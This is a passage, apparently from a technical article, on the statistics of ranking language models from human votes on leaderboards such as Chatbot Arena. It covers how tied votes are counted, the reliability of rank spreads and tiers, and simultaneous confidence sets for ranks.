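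Reweighting cannot correct for selection. An ordinary interval is valid for a model chosen in advance, but not for one chosen because it scored highest among several. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring one would have a 50% chance of an interval entirely above its true score, compared with 2.5% for a single model. Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes, which protects readers who notice the label.

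### Preferences that run in a circle

Even when the sandwich intervals are valid, the scores inside them can misdescribe particular pairs.

Suppose that three models have different strengths on three equally common kinds of prompt:

- On coding, A beats B and B beats C.
- On writing, B beats C and C beats A.
- On mathematics, C beats A and A beats B.

If the better model on each kind of prompt always wins, A beats B on two thirds of all prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts that A will beat B half the time. As votes accumulate, the width of the intervals around these scores shrinks towards zero, but the prediction remains wrong. If the platform then retired C and deleted its votes, A would lead B by 120 points.

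There is some evidence that models' strengths vary enough by topic for such circles to be possible. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts per topic, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. These results don't prove any circle exists, since they cover just two models and GPT-4 won on every topic listed.

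Chiang and colleagues also propose a score for preferences that may be circular. It averages the log-odds of winning over all the chains of pairings that lead to a language model, and it equals the Bradley–Terry score when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. But it still gives each language model a single number, and in the three-model example it would also give A, B and C equal scores.

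## How should tied votes be counted?

Voters often declare a tie. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024), 20.4% of 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models were ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025), ties made up roughly 30 to 40% of each of three Arena datasets.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for these votes, because its chances of a win and a loss already add up to 1. A platform can discard ties, count each one as half a win for both sides, or use a formula with three outcomes. The choice can change which of two models ranks higher. (Tied votes are a separate matter from tied ranks, which come from sampling error in the scores.)

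### Discarding ties or splitting them

Suppose A wins 40 of its 100 votes against B, loses 30 and ties 30. Without the ties, the score gap is ln(40/30) = 0.288, or 50 leaderboard points.

Arena splits ties instead. As Huang and colleagues describe the calculation, a win or a loss enters the fit with a weight of 2, and a tie enters as one win and one loss with a weight of 1 each. If p is the predicted chance that the first model wins, the votes contribute these terms to the log-likelihood:

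- a win: 2 log p
- a loss: 2 log(1 − p)
- a tie: log p + log(1 − p)

Halving every weight leaves the best-fitting scores unchanged, so this is the same as giving each side half a win. A then has 55 wins and B has 45, and the gap is ln(55/45) = 0.201, or 35 points. Huang and colleagues say the platform also suggested dropping all ties.

Splitting ties turns the predicted chance that A beats B into A's expected share of the points, with a tie worth half a point to each model. In the example, the fit gives A 55%, though A won only 40% of the votes.

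Splitting ties narrows the gap, but the evidence that A is better stays about as strong. With ties discarded, the standard error is 0.242 and the gap is 1.19 standard errors. With ties split, the sandwich formula gives a standard error of 0.168, so the gap is 1.20 standard errors. The standard error falls because a split tie adds less variation than a win or a loss. The simpler formula based on p(1 − p) gives a standard error of 0.201, which is too large because the formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss.

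### Formulas with three outcomes

Rao and Kupper proposed a formula for ties in 1967. A voter perceives the difference between two answers with some random error and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η. If d is the score gap θᵢ − θⱼ, the three chances are

P(i wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − η)))

P(j wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + η))

P(tie) = (exp(2η) − 1) × P(i wins) × P(j wins)

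With η = 0 there are no ties, and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

One can solve for d and η by hand from the 100 votes between A and B. A won 40 votes and failed to win 60, so d − η = ln(40/60) = −0.405. B won 30 and failed to win 70, so −d − η = ln(30/70) = −0.847. Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives d = 0.221, so η = 0.626.

Davidson's formula, from 1970, starts from the ratio between the two chances of winning. In Bradley–Terry that ratio is exp(d), and Davidson wanted to keep it after adding ties. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

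P(i wins) = exp(d/2) / D

P(j wins) = exp(−d/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D

where D = exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. In the example, exp(d) must equal 40/30, so d is 0.288, the same as with ties discarded, and ν is 0.866.

| Rule | Score gap | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 0.288 | 50 |
| Davidson | 0.288 | 50 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.221 | 38 |
| Half a win each | 0.201 | 35 |

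These gaps come from different formulas, so a 50-point gap under one rule doesn't mean a bigger advantage than a 35-point gap under another. All four rules put A ahead, as they must when there are only two models and A won more votes than it lost.

Davidson's formula gives the same ratings as discarding ties only when there is a single pair of models. On a leaderboard, all pairs usually share one value of ν, and fitting sets the models' strengths so that the formula predicts each model's actual total of wins plus half its ties. Arena's rule uses the same total, so if two models have faced the same opponents equally often, both methods always put them in the same order.

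### When the rule reverses the order

With a third model, different rules can put different models ahead. Suppose that A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with C in 100 votes. A won 60 and lost 40, with no ties. B won 35, lost 20 and tied 45. The table shows each model's lead over C.

| Rule | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Higher model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 0.405 | 0.560 | B |
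| Half a win each | 0.405 | 0.302 | A |
| Davidson, one ν for both pairs | 0.527 | 0.393 | A |
| Rao–Kupper, one η for both pairs | 0.525 | 0.270 | A |
| Davidson, a separate ν for each pair | 0.405 | 0.560 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, a separate η for each pair | 0.405 | 0.384 | A |

B leads A by 27 points if the platform discards ties, and A leads B by 18 points if it splits them. More votes wouldn't settle the disagreement, because multiplying every vote count by ten would leave the scores unchanged.

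Which model is better depends on what the reader wants. Someone who mainly wants to avoid bad answers might prefer B, which gave the worse answer in only 20 of its 100 votes, compared with 40 for A. But A won 60 times to B's 35, so someone who wants a clearly better answer than C's would choose A. Splitting ties ranks the models by wins minus losses (20 for A and 15 for B), while discarding ties ranks them by the ratio of wins to losses (1.5 for A and 1.75 for B).

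The order can reverse here only because B tied with C far more often than A did. If A and B had the same number of ties, every rule in the table would give the same order. A shared tie parameter doesn't account for the difference in tie rates, so it fits these votes badly. With it, both formulas predict about 22 ties between A and C, which never tied, and about 23 between B and C, which tied 45 times. Separate parameters reproduce the votes exactly, but the two formulas then put different models ahead.

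### Tie rates that vary between pairs

Ameli and colleagues looked for a compromise between a single tie parameter and a separate one for every pair. Their 129 models form 8,256 pairs, many more than the votes could support with reliable separate estimates. They therefore built the thresholds for all pairs from a smaller set of numbers:

H = GΦᵀ + ΦGᵀ

H is a table of the thresholds ηᵢⱼ for all pairs. G has one row per model and k columns of numbers to estimate, and Φ is a fixed table of the same shape with orthogonal columns. Adding the two products makes ηᵢⱼ equal ηⱼᵢ. In the simplest case, with one column and equal entries in Φ, the threshold is proportional to gᵢ + gⱼ, so each model has its own tendency to tie. With ten columns, or factors, there are 1,290 numbers to estimate instead of 8,256. Davidson's ν can vary between pairs in the same way.

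On the votes used for fitting, this flexibility reduced the error in predicting ties from 103.5 to 15.8 on the paper's scale. A model with more parameters almost always fits its own data better, so Ameli and colleagues also tested predictions on votes they had held back. On those votes, ten factors reduced the error from 67.4 to 32.1, but twenty factors reduced it only to 66.4 because the larger model had fitted noise in its data.

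Using ten factors halved the error on new votes. This is strong evidence that tie rates really differ between pairs of models, because extra parameters that fit only noise would not have reduced the error so much.

Ameli and colleagues also allowed for covariance, the tendency of two models to do well or badly on the same prompts. The idea goes back to Louis Thurstone, a psychologist who studied comparisons in the 1920s. Each model's performance varies around its score from prompt to prompt. The difference between two performances then has the variance

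sᵢⱼ² = sᵢᵢ + sⱼⱼ − 2sᵢⱼ′

where sᵢᵢ and sⱼⱼ are the two models' own variances and sᵢⱼ′ is their covariance. The formula for the chance of winning uses the gap divided by sᵢⱼ instead of the gap alone.

When two models tend to succeed and fail together, the difference in their performance varies less, so the same gap in scores gives the higher-scoring model a better chance of winning. A gap of 0.4 means a 60% chance if sᵢⱼ is 1 and a 69% chance if it is 0.5. Unlike in Bradley–Terry, odds don't have to multiply along a chain of comparisons. But the model with the higher score is still the favourite in every pair, so this extension cannot represent circular preferences.

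None of these changes moved the overall ranking much. Kendall's τ between the rankings from different statistical models ranged from 0.96 to 1. If τ covers all 129 language models, a value of 0.96 means about 165 of the 8,256 pairs changed order. Allowing for covariance affected ranks more than the treatment of ties did.

A platform therefore has good reason to use a more flexible formula if it wants to predict how often voters will choose a tie, but it gains less if it only wants to rank models. Even when τ is near 1, first place can still change, because swapping the top two models changes the order of only one pair.

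### Do ties depend on the prompt?

The usual rules treat a tie as evidence that two models are about equally good, but Tang and colleagues suspected that ties depend mainly on how easy the prompt is and whether it has one correct answer. If someone asks for the capital of France, almost any model will answer correctly, so a tie provides little information about which model is stronger.

Their first test measured whether ignoring ties makes ratings better at predicting votes. It used 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 votes on 13 search models and 30,000 votes on 17 models that can process images. They compared four systems that update ratings after each vote: Elo; a vote-by-vote version of Bradley–Terry; Glicko-2, a chess system that tracks how uncertain each rating is; and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live.

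For each vote, the program used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a tie, then updated the ratings. It predicted a tie if the two models' chances of winning differed by less than a set margin. Tang and colleagues chose the margin on the first 5% of the votes, using ratings that included ties, to avoid favouring their own proposal. They then repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties. The program's predictions for those ties still counted towards its accuracy.

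Ignoring ties improved average accuracy in all four systems, with relative gains of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley–Terry on the search votes, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%. Tang and colleagues report that the gains were statistically significant in 18 of 23 cases. Skipping the same number of updates at random hardly changed accuracy, so the gains didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

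When the program may predict only wins and losses, its accuracy depends on which model has the higher rating, so this measure is more relevant to a ranking. Ignoring ties raised Bradley–Terry's accuracy on this measure by 0.45 percentage points each on the text and search votes and by 0.35 on the image votes, or four or five more correct predictions per thousand decisive votes. That is a small improvement for a change that ignores about a third of the data.

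The gain from ignoring ties also may not carry over to Arena's leaderboard, which fits all votes together. Ratings that update after each vote never settle, so every tie adds some noise, which a single fit avoids. Elo doesn't track uncertainty and gained the most, which is consistent with this explanation. Repeating the comparison with Arena's method would show how much of the gain remains.

### Easy prompts and close models

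In a second test, Tang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts from 3,000 of the text votes, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The most subjective prompts had fewer ties than usual, and the other ratings made no significant difference. They report no check of GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones.

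These ratios are moderate. If the usual tie rate is 35%, a ratio of 1.37 raises it to 48%, so voters still choose a winner about half the time on the easiest prompts. A platform that discarded all ties because some prompts are too easy would also discard many ties on difficult prompts, where a tie between two equally good answers is informative.

Across all 106,000 text votes, the tie rate stayed nearly constant as the difference between the two models' ratings grew. Ties were somewhat less common only in the tenth of votes with the largest differences, with ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Tang and colleagues take this as further evidence that ties depend on the prompt and not on the models being equal.

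But the standard formulas also predict that the tie rate changes fairly little as the gap between two models grows. The next table gives the predicted rates for larger gaps, assuming that equal models tie 35% of the time.

| Score gap in points | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 87 | 34% | 33% |
| 174 | 32% | 28% |

At a gap of 174 points, Davidson's formula predicts 0.92 times as many ties as between equal models, which is within the range that Tang and colleagues measured for the largest differences. Their result is therefore consistent with his formula. It also shows that a single tie is poor evidence that two models are equal, since models far apart tie almost as often as models close together.

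Prompts also can't easily explain why one pair of models ties more often than another. Arena chooses the models without regard to the prompt, so each pair should receive a similar mix of easy and hard prompts over the same period, though the mix may differ if the pairs' votes come from different months. If B ties with C in 45% of votes and A never ties with C, the models' answers probably differ in some way. Tang and colleagues' explanation of why some votes end in ties doesn't settle the order of A and B, which depends on why their tie rates differ.

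Tang and colleagues recommend that future rating systems consider the properties of the prompt. For example, a system could give less weight to ties on very easy prompts and full weight to other ties. They didn't test such a system.

### Two good answers or two bad ones

Arena voters mean quite different things when they click "tie" and "both are bad." Someone who gets two correct translations may be satisfied with either model, but if both translations are wrong, they can't use either one.

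In the data that Huang and colleagues used, every vote is either a preference for one model or a tie, so any "both are bad" votes must appear as ties. LMArena did not explain how it handles these votes when it announced Arena-Rank, its current software. The treatment of these votes may partly explain why the share of ties ranges from 20.4% to nearly 40% across studies, since leaving them out lowers the number of ties. The datasets also come from different periods and kinds of tasks, which could affect the share.

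Treating "tie" and "both are bad" votes alike can be justified when ranking two models, because neither vote favours one over the other. But combining them loses information many readers would want. If two models both fail on 40% of legal questions, a law firm should know that before choosing either, but the gap between their scores cannot show it. The platform could publish each model's share of "both are bad" votes beside its score without changing the ranking.

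### Ties and the number of decisive votes

How ties are counted might also affect how many votes must be removed to change a ranking. Huang and colleagues reported different numbers in successive versions of their study, and the final version counts a tie as half a win for each side. For Chatbot Arena, the share of votes that had to be removed fell from about 0.02% to 0.003%. For the human votes on MT-bench, the number changed from 83 of 2,575 to 92 of 3,355.

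Ties are rarely the best votes for the search to delete. A tie counts as half a win, so its influence on the scores is proportional to ½ − p, where p is the model's predicted chance of winning. Between equal models, that influence is zero. If a model with a 90% chance of winning only ties, the factor is −0.4, compared with −0.9 if it loses. Deleting the loss therefore moves the score more than twice as far, which explains why the search deleted only wins and losses.

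Ties can still change how many deletions it takes to reverse a ranking, because they affect the scores. In the example with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, however, deleting 11 of A's wins puts B ahead whether or not the ties count. Those 11 votes are 16% of the data without ties and 11% with them, so including ties makes the ranking look more fragile even though the same number of deletions reverses it.

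Much the same holds on a leaderboard if ties are equally common in every pair. If 30% of votes are ties, counting each as half a win for each model shrinks a small score gap to about 70% of what it would be if ties were dropped. But each model then has about 1.4 times as many votes, so each deletion moves its score only about 70% as far. The two effects cancel, so the number of deletions needed to change the ranking stays almost the same.

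MT-bench roughly follows this pattern. The final dataset has 780 more votes, and if all of them are ties, the tie rate is 23%, which is plausible. Deletions rose slightly, from 83 to 92, while their share of the data fell from 3.2% to 2.7%. The larger dataset can therefore explain most of the drop in the percentage.

Chatbot Arena doesn't fit the pattern, since the number of deletions fell from nine to two. If ties had been equally common in every pair of models, the number would have stayed near nine. The larger number of votes can't explain the lower percentage, because nine of 57,477 votes would still be 0.016%, about five times the final figure.

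Unevenly distributed ties could explain the drop. The January version of GPT-4 led in the study's September 2025 draft, while the November version probably led in the final paper. Splitting ties could have moved the November version from slightly behind to barely ahead if it had more ties than the January version against strong opponents, or fewer against weak ones. The choice of rule reversed A and B in much the same way. Deleting two votes would then be enough to put the January version back in the lead.

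That explanation fits the published counts, but Huang and colleagues did not repeat the final search with the ties removed, so other changes between the versions could be responsible. Someone could check by dropping the ties from the 57,477 votes, refitting the scores and running the same search. If the January version then led and the search needed nine deletions, the treatment of ties would explain the whole change.

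## How can a leaderboard show that ranks are uncertain?

A leaderboard can show a range of possible ranks for each model, group models into tiers, or leave undecided pairs unordered. LMArena chose ranges, announcing in a blog post on 14 November 2025 that it would show a raw rank and a rank spread for each model.

### Arena's rank spread

The raw rank is the model's position by score, and no two models share one. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the model could hold, given all models' confidence intervals:

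best rank of M = 1 + number of other models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint

worst rank of M = 1 + number of other models whose upper endpoint is above M's lower endpoint

The published formulas leave out the word "other". The second formula, which gives a model's worst rank, needs it because a model's own upper endpoint is always above its lower endpoint. Counting the model itself would make every worst rank one too large, so the last of 50 models could rank 51st.

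Arena used to publish only the best rank, which put gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 in shared second place in the July 2025 example. Under the new method, the model has a raw rank of 6 and a spread from 2 to at least 10.

Four invented models show how the formulas work.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 6 | 1494 to 1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1495 ± 6 | 1489 to 1501 | 2 | 1–3 |
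| C | 1490 ± 3 | 1487 to 1493 | 3 | 2–3 |
| D | 1480 ± 3 | 1477 to 1483 | 4 | 4–4 |

No model's interval lies entirely above B's, so B's best rank is 1. A and C have upper endpoints above B's lower endpoint of 1489, but D does not, so B's worst rank is 3.

LMArena says two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule is too loose, because it counts A and C as tied. Both of their spreads include rank 2, but A's interval starts at 1494 and C's ends at 1493, so A is better if both intervals contain the true scores. In that case, A can be second only if B is first, which puts C third. If the errors are independent, the 10-point gap between A's and C's estimated scores is 2.9 standard errors.

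Two models whose score intervals overlap always have overlapping rank spreads, but their spreads can also overlap when their intervals don't. A reader comparing two models should therefore look at their score intervals or, preferably, at an interval for the gap between their scores.

A few votes can change the best or worst rank in a model's spread, just as they could change the first-ranked group under the earlier rule. The intervals of A and C are only one point apart. If p(1 − p) averages 0.2, as in the earlier arithmetic, A has about 16,000 votes. Deleting 21 of A's wins, each of which it had only a 10% chance of getting, would then lower its score by a point. This would change C's best rank from 2 to 1 and A's worst rank from 2 to 3.

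### Testing all pairs together

Arena's rank spreads, like the earlier rule, are based on separate 95% intervals, so the chance that at least one spread is wrong grows with the number of models listed.

Suppose 50 models are equally good, with independent errors and intervals of equal width. Every model's true rank is 1, because no other model is better. But in about 81% of samples, at least one model's interval would lie entirely above another's, and the formula would wrongly exclude the lower model from first place. With four such models, this would happen in about 3% of samples. The risk is lower on a real leaderboard, because most models there are not equally good.

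*Inference for Ranks* (Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm, 2024) presents a method that controls this error for the whole list. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) applies it to votes on language models.

1. Estimate the score gap for every pair of models, with its standard error.
2. Simulate the estimation errors many times. In each simulation, divide every gap's error by its standard error and note the largest result, ignoring signs.
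3. Take the value that these largest results stay below in 95% of simulations, and call it t.
4. Give every gap an interval of t standard errors on each side. If the interval excludes zero, the order of that pair is settled.
5. A model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models settled above it. Its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number settled below it.

Because t comes from the largest error among all pairs, there is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true gaps. When they do, every model's true rank is also within its range. Statisticians call these ranges a simultaneous confidence set. The 95% figure is approximate and gets more accurate as votes accumulate.

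Someone who cares about only one model can run the same steps on just the pairs that include it. This gives a marginal confidence set, which is usually narrower because fewer comparisons can go wrong, but its guarantee covers only that model. *csranks* (2024) describes an R package that computes both kinds of set, as well as sets for the best few competitors. The package also offers a stepwise refinement that can narrow the ranges.

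The next table gives the gap needed to settle an order when every score has an interval of ±6 points and errors are independent.

| Rule | Standard errors | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Test of one pair chosen in advance | 1.96 | 8.5 |
| Arena's separate intervals | 2.77 | 12.0 |
| Marginal set for one of 50 models | 3.13 | 13.6 |
| Simultaneous set for all 50 models | 4.00 | 17.3 |

Arena's rule is stricter than necessary for comparing a single pair of models, but too lenient to cover all the models in a list of 50 at once. For four models, the simultaneous threshold is only about 2.6 standard errors. The joint method gives A, B, C and D the same ranges as Arena's formula, and its 95% guarantee covers all four together.

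Two models tied for first could both count as first or both as second, depending on how rank is defined. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that the guarantee that the ranges cover the true rank holds under any reasonable definition.

A platform could also keep separate intervals and widen some of them. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a procedure by Gao and colleagues that uses an ordinary interval for the model of interest and slightly wider ones for its rivals. The procedure then counts the rivals' intervals that lie entirely above and entirely below the model's interval, much as Arena does. This would be a small change to Arena's method, but it provides a guarantee for one model at a time.

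### Ranks for different kinds of prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score depend on the prompt. They selected ten models from a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes and left out tied votes. Prompts in the dataset can have one or more of ten tags, such as code or mathematics, and each tag raises or lowers a model's score. They computed a marginal 95% range for every model on prompts with a single tag.

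| Tag | Highest-ranked model | Its range | Models that could be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen-Max | 1–4 | 4 |
| Creative writing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1–7 | 6 |
| Complexity | ChatGPT-4o | 1–5 | 5 |
| Creativity | Grok-4 | 1–2 | 2 |
| Domain knowledge | Grok-4 | 1–5 | 5 |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek-R1 | 1–8 | 8 |
| Real world | ChatGPT-4o | 1–4 | 4 |
| Specificity | Grok-4 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical accuracy | ChatGPT-4o | 1–6 | 6 |
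| Mathematics | Qwen-Max | 1–7 | 6 |

Only two of the 100 ranges contain a single rank. Grok-4 is first on prompts tagged for specificity, and Amazon Nova is last on creativity. For problem solving, any of the ten models except Grok-4 and Llama-4 Maverick could be first.

Even these wide ranges may understate the uncertainty. With 100 marginal 95% ranges, about five could miss the true rank, and Grok-4's first place stands out partly because it is the most striking of 100 results. Avelar Menendez and colleagues also split multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, although the same person judged every turn in a conversation.

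In another example, they ranked five older models separately for prompts of different lengths. The ranges of possible ranks widened as prompts grew longer. For extremely long prompts, every model's range ran from 1 to 5, so the votes didn't rule out any rank for any model.

Many users need only a shortlist. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proposes sorting models into three groups for each task: those certainly in the top k, those certainly outside it, and those unresolved. In the four-model example, A is certainly in the top 2 and D is certainly outside it, while B and C are unresolved. A firm that wants to test two models would include A and could choose between B and C by price.

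### Checking the list repeatedly

A 95% guarantee normally applies to one planned look at the data. But readers check LMArena all the time, and its changelog records new models several times a week. Each update adds another chance for a range to be wrong.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured this effect for benchmarks with fixed test questions. They simulated six equally accurate models and recomputed ordinary rank ranges 200 times as answers came in. At least one range was wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

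Their remedy uses an imaginary gambler for each pair of models. The gambler starts with 1 unit and, on every question, bets a fixed fraction of the current total that the first model will outscore the second. If the fraction is 0.25, the total grows by 25% when only the first model is right, shrinks by 25% when only the second is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the first model isn't really better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often anyone checks. After 20 questions that only the first model gets right and 5 that only the second gets right, the gambler has 20.6 units.

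That threshold is enough for one pair of models. For a whole list, a simple correction multiplies it by the number of ordered pairs, so with 50 models the gambler must reach 49,000 units. Khosravi and Huo also give an exact version that can settle more pairs because it uses the logical links between them.

Their method requires every model to answer the same questions, so Arena could not apply it unchanged to votes. For votes, they point to Gu and colleagues (2026), who test each ordered pair of models at a much stricter level so that the rank ranges remain valid under repeated checks. Readers who follow a leaderboard from week to week need this kind of guarantee, but the stricter tests take longer to settle an order.

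### Tiers and partial orders

Tiers are easier to read than ranges, but grouping models by overlapping intervals can produce inconsistent tiers. For example, model A's interval may overlap B's, and B's may overlap C's, while A's doesn't overlap C's. Putting all three in one tier hides the evidence that A is better than C. Splitting them separates B from A or C, although the votes don't establish that B is better or worse than either.

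Khosravi and Huo define a model's tier as 1 plus the length of the longest chain of settled comparisons above it. In the four-model example, the settled comparisons are that A is better than C and that A, B and C are all better than D. A and B are in tier 1, C is in tier 2 because A is above it, and D is in tier 3 because A is above C and C is above D.

A model in tier 3 therefore ranks third or worse, and the order of two models in the same tier is always undecided. The order of models in different tiers can be undecided too. B is in tier 1 and C is in tier 2, although their intervals overlap, so readers could easily conclude that B is better when the votes don't establish that.

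A diagram avoids this problem by showing only the settled comparisons. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) adapted the Hasse diagram, a standard way to draw a partial order, for language models. Lines run down from better models to worse ones. In the example, they run from A to C, from C to D, and from B to D. A and D need no direct line because the path through C already implies their order. No downward path connects B with A or C, so those pairs stay undecided.

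Such a diagram can also hold more information than a list of ranges. Suppose the votes show only that W is better than X and that Y is better than Z. The ranges are then 1–3 for W and Y and 2–4 for X and Z. The order W, Z, Y, X fits these ranges, but the diagram rules it out because Y must rank above Z.

Wang and colleagues also test whether one model is better than another on every prompt in a field, which is a stronger claim than most leaderboards make. This would matter to a hospital that can't accept a model that is better on average but worse for some kinds of patient. The diagram is clear for four models, but with 100 models and hundreds of undecided pairs, few readers could follow the lines.

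### Allowing equal scores

When the methods above leave a pair undecided, the two competitors may be equally strong or may just have too few votes to separate them. Pearce and Erosheva's rank-clustered Bradley–Terry model tries to distinguish these cases by allowing several competitors to have exactly the same score. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) describes how their model works and proposes another method for rankings with equal scores.

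The method is Bayesian, so it starts with probabilities for different groupings and updates them with the results. It draws the number of distinct ranks from a Poisson distribution, then draws one strength for each rank. The output includes the probability that any two competitors belong to the same group. An example shows these probabilities for pairs of NBA teams, using results from the 2023–24 season.

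Telling a buyer that two models have a 90% chance of being equal would be more useful than saying "undecided". But that probability depends on the starting assumptions, called the prior. For paired comparisons, Pearce and Erosheva suggest settings that encourage grouping, and according to the 2025 paper, their method also favours groups of similar size. There are 252 ways to divide ten competitors into an upper and a lower five, but only 10 ways to divide them into one leader and nine others. A prior that treats all divisions alike therefore makes a lone leader much less likely than an even split.

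Voters are also unlikely to like two different language models exactly equally. Equal scores are best understood as a simplification that ignores differences too small to matter. A platform could instead state the largest gap it ignores.

### Shared ranks on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from votes in the company's chat application. Users occasionally see a second answer from another model and choose between the two. Scale AI fits a Bradley–Terry model with adjustments for style and uses the bootstrap to compute an interval for each score. It publishes only each model's best rank, a practice that Arena dropped two months later.

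The table lists the top eight of the 13 models on 20 September 2025. The last column shows the spreads that Arena's formulas give for Scale AI's intervals.

| Model | Score | Interval | Published rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1112.6 | 1105.3 to 1121.7 | 1 | 1–1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1093.6 | 1086.7 to 1102.6 | 2 | 2–2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075.0 | 1070.3 to 1081.4 | 3 | 3–6 |
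| GPT-4.1 | 1068.5 | 1064.0 to 1075.6 | 3 | 3–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 1067.2 | 1057.5 to 1075.1 | 3 | 3–7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1065.8 | 1058.3 to 1071.7 | 3 | 3–7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1059.8 | 1052.9 to 1068.2 | 4 | 4–7 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 1039.3 | 1032.3 to 1045.6 | 8 | 8–10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is fourth here because only three models have intervals entirely above its own. In a sports table it would be seventh, because four models share third place. The step from 4 to 8 marks a clear difference, but the step from 3 to 4 doesn't, because Gemini's interval overlaps those of three of the four models in third place. Readers can't tell these steps apart from the published ranks alone and have to check the intervals.

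In March 2026, Scale AI's live list showed two models at rank 1 and the next at rank 2, because only one of the leaders was clearly ahead of it. Shared ranks show that the order within a group is uncertain, but they give only the best case for each model. Arena's spread also gives the worst case, so readers can see that Gemini 2.5 Pro could be seventh.

### When the range covers most of the list

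*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. Someone choosing a model for mathematics learns little from its position on such a list.

Specialized leaderboards are prone to uncertain ranks because they use only some of the votes. LMArena's Expert leaderboard, introduced in November 2025, covers 5.5% of all prompts. With that share of the votes, its confidence intervals would be about 4.3 times as wide as those on the full leaderboard. LMArena says these harder prompts separate models more sharply, but the gaps between models' scores would also have to be about 4.3 times as large to make up for having fewer votes.

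A model can have a wide range of possible ranks even when the choice between models carries little risk, because 29 models can score within a few points of each other. If the interval for the top model's lead over the 29th runs from −5 to 25 points, the top model should win between 49% and 54% of votes between the two. A buyer could then reasonably choose the cheaper one. The range of ranks doesn't show this, because it counts rivals without measuring the gaps between their scores.

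The count also depends on which models the platform lists. In LMArena's example, four models could have been first, and two of them were the same Claude model with and without extended thinking. Adding five near-copies of a model can widen its range by five ranks even if its score stays just as precise.

More votes would narrow the ranges. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. It expected the intervals to narrow and the ranks to settle faster. But these chats had longer and harder prompts, and their votes introduced two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both biases.

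Sargent and colleagues propose using a language model as an additional judge. Suppose that 500 people compare A with B and A wins 52% of the votes. The judge gives A a win rate of 56% on the same 500 prompts and 58% on 10,000 others. The judge overrates A, but the difference between its two results suggests that the 500 prompts suited A slightly less well than usual. The method multiplies this 2-point difference by a weight and adds it to the human result. With a weight of 0.57, the estimate is 53.1%.

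The method chooses the weight from the data. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of prompts, the best weight in this example is about 0.57, and the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.8 percentage points. It would take about 260 more human votes to get the same reduction without the judge. If the judge's verdicts are useless, the weight shrinks towards zero and the human votes decide the result.

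Sargent and colleagues tested the method with real prompts, answers and judge scores, but partly simulated the voting. The method gave narrower intervals than human votes alone and settled more of the order between models. In fully simulated tests, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also proved that an imperfect judge can't fully replace random sampling of pairs, so a platform would still have to collect human votes on comparisons it might prefer to skip.

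Narrower ranges help only if readers use them. LMArena credits its users' suggestions for the rank spread, but its announcement reports no test of how people read it. The list is sorted by raw rank and gives every model a different number, so a hurried reader can take it as a strict order and ignore the spread. A trial could test this by showing people the same scores with raw ranks alone, with spreads, or in groups, and asking them whether the first model is better than the second.

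## Can rankings be made less sensitive to a few votes?

A rank spread shows that a model's position is uncertain, but not how few votes could change it. A platform could publish that number too. It could also combine the votes under a different rule, or collect votes that give more information about the difference between two models.

### Deletion counts beside the ranks

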